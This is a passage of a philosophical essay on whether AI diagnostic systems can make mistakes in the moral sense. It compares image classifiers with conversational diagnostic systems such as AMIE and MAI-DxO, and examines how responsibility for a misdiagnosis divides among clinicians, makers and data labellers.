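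Her definition of diagnosis is also a little narrow, because mammography finds cancers in women who have no symptoms to explain. She could widen it to include signs of disease the patient has not noticed, and Π would still not meet it.

The comparison is also uneven, since Ω is an ideal doctor and Π has all the limits of a real machine. This is fair if the aim is to define diagnosis. A hurried doctor who skips half the history is still attempting what Ω does, and we can criticize her by that standard. The comparison is less fair as an estimate of what T would lose by relying on Π, because that depends on the doctor he would otherwise see. If he would see none, Π's report might be better than nothing. Babushkina accepts that Ω's approach has flaws, and she argues neither for nor against using AI in diagnosis. She objects to replacing the whole procedure with pattern matching.

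### Systems that take a history and order tests

Π has the limits of an image classifier. Babushkina and Votsis explained in a 2022 paper that they focused on deep neural networks because medicine uses them so widely, and left other types of machine learning for separate analysis. That focus does not exclude language models, which are also deep neural networks. Developers have since built language-model systems that question patients, form hypotheses and order tests, none of which Π can do. Babushkina does not discuss such systems in the paper on diagnosis, so applying her premises to them tests her argument beyond what she claims.

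In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues tried Google's system AMIE on real patients at a primary care clinic in Boston. Patients typed to AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment, while a physician watched the chat. AMIE keeps a running summary of the patient, a ranked list of possible diagnoses and a list of missing information, and uses these to generate its questions. Before giving an assessment, it summarizes the information it has gathered and invites corrections.

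One hundred patients completed the chat, and 98 of them went on to their appointments. Eight weeks later, three internists read the patients' charts and agreed on final diagnoses. The final diagnosis was among AMIE's first seven suggestions in 88 cases (90%), among its first three in 73 (75%) and first in 55 (56%). Physicians who did not know which lists were AMIE's and which were the clinicians' found no significant difference in quality between them (p = 0.6). They rated the clinicians' management plans as more practical (p = 0.003) and more cost-effective (p = 0.004) than AMIE's. The supervising physicians never had to stop a chat for safety reasons. *The Lancet* has since published the study, according to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*.

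Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) notes that the study had no control group and that Google's parent company paid for it. The clinicians received AMIE's list before seeing the patient, although some did not have time to read it. In 52 of the 98 cases, no diagnostic test confirmed the final diagnosis, so it rested on clinical judgment. AMIE's accuracy tended to be higher in those cases. Some of its agreement with the final diagnoses may therefore come from its influence on the clinicians.

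In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) compared a Microsoft system, MAI-DxO, with doctors working on the same simulated cases. They turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises that begin with two or three sentences about the patient. The doctor or AI system then asks questions, orders tests and commits to a diagnosis. One language model has the full case file and reveals findings only on request, and another grades the final answer. In MAI-DxO, a single language model plays all five roles on a panel. One role tracks the three most likely diagnoses and their probabilities, and another looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis.

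Using OpenAI's o3 model, MAI-DxO reached 79.9% accuracy at about $2,400 per case in tests and visits, or 85.5% at $7,184. On the 56 newest cases, twenty-one doctors, mostly in primary care, averaged 19.9% accuracy at $2,963 per case. The doctors were at a disadvantage because they could not look anything up or refer a patient to a specialist. In a later version of the study, published in *Science* in October 2026, the system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians who used textbooks and the internet, according to The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). The system also scored 80% on a separate set of emergency department cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*.

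In one of the original cases, the system did something close to Ω's work. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitizer. Used on its own, o3 settled on a toxic reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan among other tests and gave a wrong diagnosis, at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO listed poisons available in a hospital in its first round and queried hand sanitizer before ordering any tests. A targeted test then confirmed the answer, bringing the total cost to $795.

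### Which of her premises survive

Babushkina's main reason for not attributing the mistake to Π was that Π never tried to answer T's question. That is hard to say of MAI-DxO, which chooses questions and tests to distinguish between competing explanations of a patient's illness. She could reply that, by the internal criterion, a language model's real task is to produce likely text, and diagnosis is only what observers hope for. But she describes the internal criterion both as the goal that exists "for the algorithm" and as the task the agent is actually carrying out. For an X-ray classifier, these are the same. For MAI-DxO they differ, because Microsoft's team built the diagnostic procedure out of instructions without retraining the underlying model. If only the training target counted, a medical student who had studied purely to pass exams could never count as trying to diagnose anyone.

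Researchers can also identify the steps of the diagnostic process at which such systems fail. In *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations*, Proniakin, Fajardo and colleagues (2025) had language models play both doctor and patient, and used other models to find what went wrong. They collected 7,010 failures, including 593 in listing possible diagnoses and 202 in choosing tests. The count is rough, since medical experts confirmed only 211 of the 299 they checked. Proniakin and colleagues call all of these "mistakes", without Babushkina's distinction between mistakes and errors. Still, Ω can fail by choosing the wrong test, which Π could not do because she orders no tests.

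Her point about the patient's physical reality still partly holds. AMIE takes a history but cannot press on a patient's abdomen, and in the study it had no access to health records. MAI-DxO can request examination findings, but in the benchmark another program supplies them. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) reports a study of 120 telehealth consultations, 30 in each of four arms, one of which used a Google system that can see and hear patients. The system scored 73.33% for differential diagnosis, the list of possible explanations, against 84.17% for primary care physicians. Some of the largest gaps were in empathy and in asking about past illnesses and other parts of the body, which belong to the first step of Ω's procedure.

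Babushkina also said that Π cannot know the limits of her own method. MAI-DxO looks for evidence against its leading hypothesis and sometimes changes course, so it has something like Ω's ability to doubt. AMIE gives more reason for caution, because Brodeur and colleagues found that its uncertainty fell over the conversation in much the same way whether its final list was right or wrong. A patient or clinician therefore could not take its growing confidence as a sign that it was correct.

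The evidence is thinnest on the patient's own goals. MAI-DxO accounts for the cost of tests, but Nori and colleagues say that a practical system would also have to consider risk, discomfort and waiting times. None of their cases involved a healthy patient, so they could not measure how often the system finds disease where there is none. T might care as much about such false positives as about a rare diagnosis.

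The comparison between Π and Ω shows that image classifiers do something other than diagnosing, but it no longer shows this for every AI system. For a system like MAI-DxO, Babushkina would have to rely mainly on the first burden, which is to explain what the system is and why it can own a mistake. Good diagnostic scores do not meet that burden, because they do not show that the system aims at the truth in the sense her first constraint requires. But she has less to say against someone who tries to meet it, since her most detailed argument was about a machine that only compares pictures.

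## Placing responsibility with people, and how the paper has been cited

If an AI system cannot be responsible for a wrong diagnosis, the people involved may still try to avoid responsibility by calling it an accident. Babushkina expects this excuse to tempt clinicians, as offloading responsibility onto the system does, because they feel that the decision was never quite theirs.

Babushkina reserves the word "accident" for harm that was nobody's fault and that no one could reasonably be expected to foresee and prevent. This excludes harm that happened because someone concealed or ignored useful knowledge, or was unwilling to obtain or use it. She thinks such knowledge exists for AI systems, because engineers know what kind of processing a network does, where its limits lie and how to interpret its results, even if the doctors who use it often get a poor account of this.

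Whether the doctor is responsible depends largely on what counts as available knowledge. Nobody may be able to explain exactly why a deep network gave T's X-ray a particular score, but his doctor can still know that the network compared one image with a few labeled collections and did not use his symptoms. This is more like knowing a drug's maximum dose than knowing its full chemistry.

Some misdiagnoses would still be accidents. If a validated network misses five pneumonias in every hundred, a hospital can foresee that the network will miss some, but not which ones. When the doctor has also taken a history, examined the patient and found nothing suspicious, she may have done all one could reasonably expect of her.

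### What clinicians and makers owe

Babushkina concludes that professionals who use AI have epistemic responsibilities, which are duties to know certain things before relying on a system. She states these as an imperative that, when a diagnosis rests primarily on an AI system's output, people should take all precautions against mistakes caused by misunderstanding what the system is, misinterpreting its output or relying on it too much.

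The imperative does not specify who must take these precautions. Babushkina suggests two possible faults for further discussion. A clinician might be negligent if they fail to use available knowledge about the system and its limits. A maker might breach the principles of responsible design by failing to establish how the system works, what its limits are and how to interpret its results, or by failing to give professional users this information.

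For the clinician's side, she borrows a set of competencies that Sand and colleagues proposed in 2021. A doctor should:

- judge whether an output is reasonable for the diagnosis she is making
- know and understand the data that go into the system
- understand how specific the system's task is
- be aware that her own skills may decline as she relies on it
- assess, monitor and report how its outputs develop over time
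- tell the patient about the uncertainty, including the system's sensitivity (the share of sick people it flags) and specificity (the share of healthy people it clears).

The duty about declining skills may be the hardest for a doctor to meet alone, because losing the skills would also make the loss harder to notice. According to *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026), pathologists who hand over the routine part of examining smears to an AI system may lose the fluency they need to recognize when it is wrong.

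In their 2022 paper, Babushkina and Votsis paired the duties of clinicians with those of the makers of diagnostic AI systems. They argued that clinicians should understand how a system reaches its recommendation, so makers should describe the process realistically and not suggest that the machine recognizes diseases. Clinicians should know the system's limits, so makers should supply a manual that describes the model, its training data and the cases it cannot handle because of them. Clinicians should also weigh the output alongside other diagnostic evidence, and makers should warn them to do so.

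### Reading "85% pneumonia"

Babushkina and Votsis imagine a system that reports "85% pneumonia, 10% cancer, and 5% tuberculosis" to show how easily a doctor can misread an output. The doctor infers that the patient most likely has pneumonia, then that the patient does have it, and prescribes the treatment. Babushkina and Votsis reject the first inference, but the doctor could defend it in two ways.

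As with agent Π, the network's figure only measures how closely an image matches a collection that somebody labelled "pneumonia", and the match may rest on irrelevant background, like the snow behind the wolves. She could misread the figure as meaning that the case closely resembles pneumonia.

She could also take it to mean that 85 out of 100 such patients had pneumonia. Babushkina and Votsis reply that the training images do not reflect how often each disease occurs in a population or over time. The conditions are also not mutually exclusive.

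They prefer to read the figure as a degree of possibility, a concept from Lotfi Zadeh's work on fuzzy sets, which things can belong to by degrees. In Zadeh's example, Hans could easily eat three eggs for breakfast, so the possibility is 1, but he rarely does, so the probability is 0.1. On this reading, 85% is the degree to which the X-ray belongs to the set labeled "pneumonia", and the doctor needs other evidence to judge how probable the disease is.

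Their case against the frequency reading goes somewhat too far. Suppose a network does not distinguish between certain training images, and a share *q* of them are labelled "pneumonia". Under the penalty formula described earlier, if positive and negative images count equally, the average penalty for an output *p* is −*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*). This is lowest when *p* equals *q*, so training pushes the output towards the frequency of the label among similar training images.

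But the Stanford group counted the rare positive images more heavily. If a positive image counts *w* times as much as a negative one, the penalty is lowest when *p* = *wq*/(*wq* + 1 − *q*). With a weight of 99, the output would be about 92% for a group of images of which only 10% carry the label, so a doctor who read it as "most likely pneumonia" would be badly wrong even if every label were correct.

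Engineers can correct such distortions by calibrating the system, which means comparing its outputs with confirmed diagnoses and rescaling the outputs accordingly. So Babushkina and Votsis are right that the number alone does not justify "most likely". But a maker who has calibrated the system on patients like the doctor's, and tells her so, can supply part of the missing justification.

### Tracing one wrong diagnosis

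Suppose a doctor uses a classifier that gives patient T's X-ray the scores from Babushkina's story, 10% for condition x, 40% for y and 50% for w. She treats him for w, but he has y. His history pointed clearly to y, so any properly trained doctor could have diagnosed him correctly, and the mistake was preventable.

The classifier does not aim at the truth and cannot reconsider its result, so at most it made an error. Even if it is more than a tool, it only compared images and did not try to explain T's symptoms. The misdiagnosis was not an accident either, because the doctor could have learned how little the score meant. Even on the most generous reading, a score of 50% left an even chance that T did not have w. The mistake is the doctor's, because she misread the output and relied on it too much.

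The answer changes if whoever prepared the training images had labeled many cases of y as w. The classifier would then have matched T's X-ray to the right group of images but under the wrong label, which the doctor could not have seen on her screen. Part of the responsibility would move to the people who prepared or accepted the labels, provided they could have asked specialists to check them. Testing might not have exposed the problem if the test labels had the same flaw. The doctor would still be partly responsible because she also neglected T's history.

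If the labels were fine but the maker knew that the classifier performed badly on patients of T's age and left this out of the manual, the mistake would not be an accident, and the maker would have breached the principles of responsible design. The doctor would have a better excuse, but not an automatic one. Babushkina says in her later paper that people who blame third parties for hiding crucial information must show that they had sufficient grounds to trust those parties, or were forced to act. An independent test of the classifier would probably give the doctor such grounds, but a sales brochure would not.

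If the manual did contain the warning, and the doctor read it but still treated T based on the score, the fault is hers alone. This is the clearest case of what Babushkina proposes to call negligence.

Responsibility is harder to assign in real disputes. *Research on intellectual property rights and legal liability definition* found mismatched liability in five of the seven disputes it traced to a defective algorithm and in four of the seven it traced to improper use. Some developers were held liable for how hospitals had used their software. The cases are too few for the rates to mean much, but mismatches occurred in both kinds of dispute.

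### Preventing harm while deciding

All these verdicts come after T has received the wrong treatment. In *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*, published in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, Babushkina considers the time before anyone acts, when harm is only possible. Someone deciding whether to adopt the animal that may be a wolf could be ready to accept punishment if it is one, yet do nothing to find out first.

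Babushkina derives a duty to find out by revising the adopter's reasoning step by step. The adopter starts with the rule that she should adopt the animal only if it is a dog. But she has to act on her belief about the animal, so the rule becomes "If I am right that it is a dog, I have a good reason to adopt it." Her belief comes entirely from the classifier, so she must ask whether its output is a good reason to believe that the animal is a dog. If the output is not a good reason, she does not know enough to choose.

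Babushkina concludes that anyone who uses an AI output in a moral decision must evaluate it as a reason, because the people who depend on the decision are vulnerable. T's doctor would have to ask whether a score of 50% is a good reason to believe that T has w. If it isn't, she should look for other evidence or accept that she is risking his health.

Babushkina also says that if a belief based on such an output is correct, it is largely by luck. She compares AI with flipping a coin or asking a stranger, since none of these guarantees knowledge. This is too strong for a classifier tested carefully on patients like T. She accepts that uncertain methods can be sound if we can spell out the conditions under which they work, and good validation partly does that. The doctor would still have to find out whether the validation covered patients like hers.

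A reviewer asked Babushkina how far people must go in evaluating everything that influences their decisions, including habits and social scripts. She replied that AI is unique because it takes over parts of decision-making in previously unknown ways. She explains why AI deserves special scrutiny but not how much is enough, which a doctor with ten minutes per patient would want to know.

### Can clinicians carry these duties?

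Interviews with doctors suggest many could not meet a demanding version of these duties. In *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. Most of the clinicians said they lacked the technical expertise or resources to assess a system independently. They relied on others, often the developers, and on institutions such as expert review boards. One said doctors would not be able to understand everything about an AI model and would not need to.

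Some clinicians experimented instead. One described entering an age of 70 for an unusually fit 80-year-old, to see how a more vital patient would respond to the treatment. This can teach a doctor how the system behaves, but it does not validate the system, and the result is for a hypothetical patient. The sample was small, 18 of the 26 clinicians invited had declined, and all the participants worked in academic or specialized centers.

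Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues (2026), in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, held interviews and focus groups with 16 patients in Belgium and interviewed 11 physicians. The patients wanted an identifiable physician to be responsible for every decision. The physicians accepted this, but said they did not control how AI systems were designed or how they worked. One radiologist complained that the software was not worth the money if doctors still had to supervise everything and remain responsible. Another said that the software always gives an answer and never responds that it does not know.

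A London general practitioner quoted in *Implementation challenges of artificial intelligence (AI) in primary care* had a similar experience with C the Signs, a tool that gave percentages for possible cancers. The doctor first thought the tool had taken the responsibility away, then realized somebody still had to act on the figures, and was unsure which tests to order.

Babushkina can reply that her imperative applies only when a diagnosis rests primarily on the AI output. A doctor who cannot assess a classifier can treat its score as a hint and base the diagnosis on the patient's history, an examination and tests. The doctor doesn't have to inspect the code either, just as she doesn't have to repeat the drug trials behind a maximum dose. She needs to know what the output means and where it stops being reliable, and the maker has to tell her. Similarly, the Dutch clinicians cared more about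 how to interpret an output and how much weight to give it than about the model's inner workings.

This reply makes the duties manageable but weakens the case for buying the software. One of the Belgian radiologists said the group looked at scans the same way as before and saved no time. A hospital that bought the system to spare its doctors some diagnostic work may press them to rely on the output more than they can justify.

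Doctors also have little professional guidance on how much checking is enough, because norms for responsible use are not yet settled, according to *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* It recommends that doctors explicitly confirm each AI recommendation before it enters the medical record. This would record who accepted each recommendation, though a hurried doctor could confirm one without evaluating it.

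### Taking on responsibility without fault

Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, imagine a radiologist who suspects that a tumor is malignant. An AI system that has proved more accurate than radiologists classifies the tumor as benign with high confidence. The radiologist defers to the system and does not recommend a biopsy. The tumor turns out to be malignant, and the patient dies.

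Lang and colleagues assume that moral responsibility requires both knowledge and control. Nobody could have known where an opaque system would fail, so they think part of the responsibility has no owner. They divide what is missing into four gaps:

- anticipating where the system will go wrong
- explaining its conclusions to patients
- answering for harm after it has happened
- preventing the same error from happening again.

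Lang and colleagues propose that people voluntarily take on these responsibilities. Clinicians and hospitals would explain the system's conclusions and answer for harm, while developers would anticipate errors and keep them from recurring. The radiologist might apologize to the patient or family, the hospital might help with their losses, and the developers would keep improving the system. Lang and colleagues think refusing would not be blameworthy but would still be wrong, because everyone involved chose to build or use a system knowing that it would sometimes fail in ways they could not predict.

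For Babushkina, clinicians have their duties because of their professional competence, not because they volunteer for them. She would first ask whether the radiologist had evaluated his reasons. Did the system's record cover tumors like this one? Why did he drop his suspicion when a biopsy could have tested it? If he has no good answers, he relied on the system too much, and treating him as a blameless volunteer would be too generous.

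If he does have good answers, there may have been no preventable mistake, and the proposal by Lang and colleagues is more helpful because it at least settles who should talk to the family. Babushkina's idea of responsibility includes repairing harm, but she connects it closely with owning mistakes and gives less guidance on what to do when nobody made one.

It also carries a risk. A radiologist who says "it was my fault" when it was not becomes an object of blame without being the wrongdoer. That is how Babushkina defines a moral substitute, although here the substitute is human. Lang and colleagues reduce the risk by sharing the burden and by emphasizing answerability over blame. Yet in the apology they suggest, the radiologist says he failed the patient, which a grieving family could easily take as a confession.

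### How others have used the paper

Few citations of Babushkina's paper can be traced. The University of Twente's record for *Are we justified attributing a mistake in diagnosis* shows 188 downloads and no citation count. In her *Philosophy of AI* paper, Babushkina cites her work on blaming robots and her paper with Votsis, but not the diagnosis paper.

One outside work that does use Babushkina's paper is Burton's (2025) *Potential legal issues arising from the use of artificial intelligence*, a short article on eye care and UK law. Burton asks who should be liable when an AI system contributes to a misdiagnosis. He agrees with Babushkina that the system cannot realistically be an object of blame. But he also says that she traces any incorrect result to a programmer's mistake in syntax, and from this he infers that the relevant claim would "conclusively" be negligence against the system's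 creator.

Babushkina does not make this claim about syntax, which is only one item in her list of misapplications, alongside causes such as the wrong type of data. She also accepts that tools themselves can be inaccurate or broken. The misreading is understandable, since she puts a programmer's bug "on the side of the user", whereas *High-reward, high-risk technologies* separates coding errors from misuse.

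The legal conclusion does not follow either. Babushkina explicitly sets legal liability aside, and when she discusses negligence, she means the clinician's. She proposes that makers are at fault when they breach responsible design, but she does not present this as a legal claim. Even a real syntax mistake would not settle a negligence case, because the patient would still have to show that the programmer owed a duty of care, fell below a reasonable standard and caused the harm.

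Burton is closer to Babushkina's position on how a UK misdiagnosis claim would work. He says a court would ask whether a reasonable clinician with the same information would have depended on it in the same way. A court asking this about T's doctor would have to consider what she knew about the classifier, what she could have found out, and why she thought a score of 50% was enough to begin treatment.
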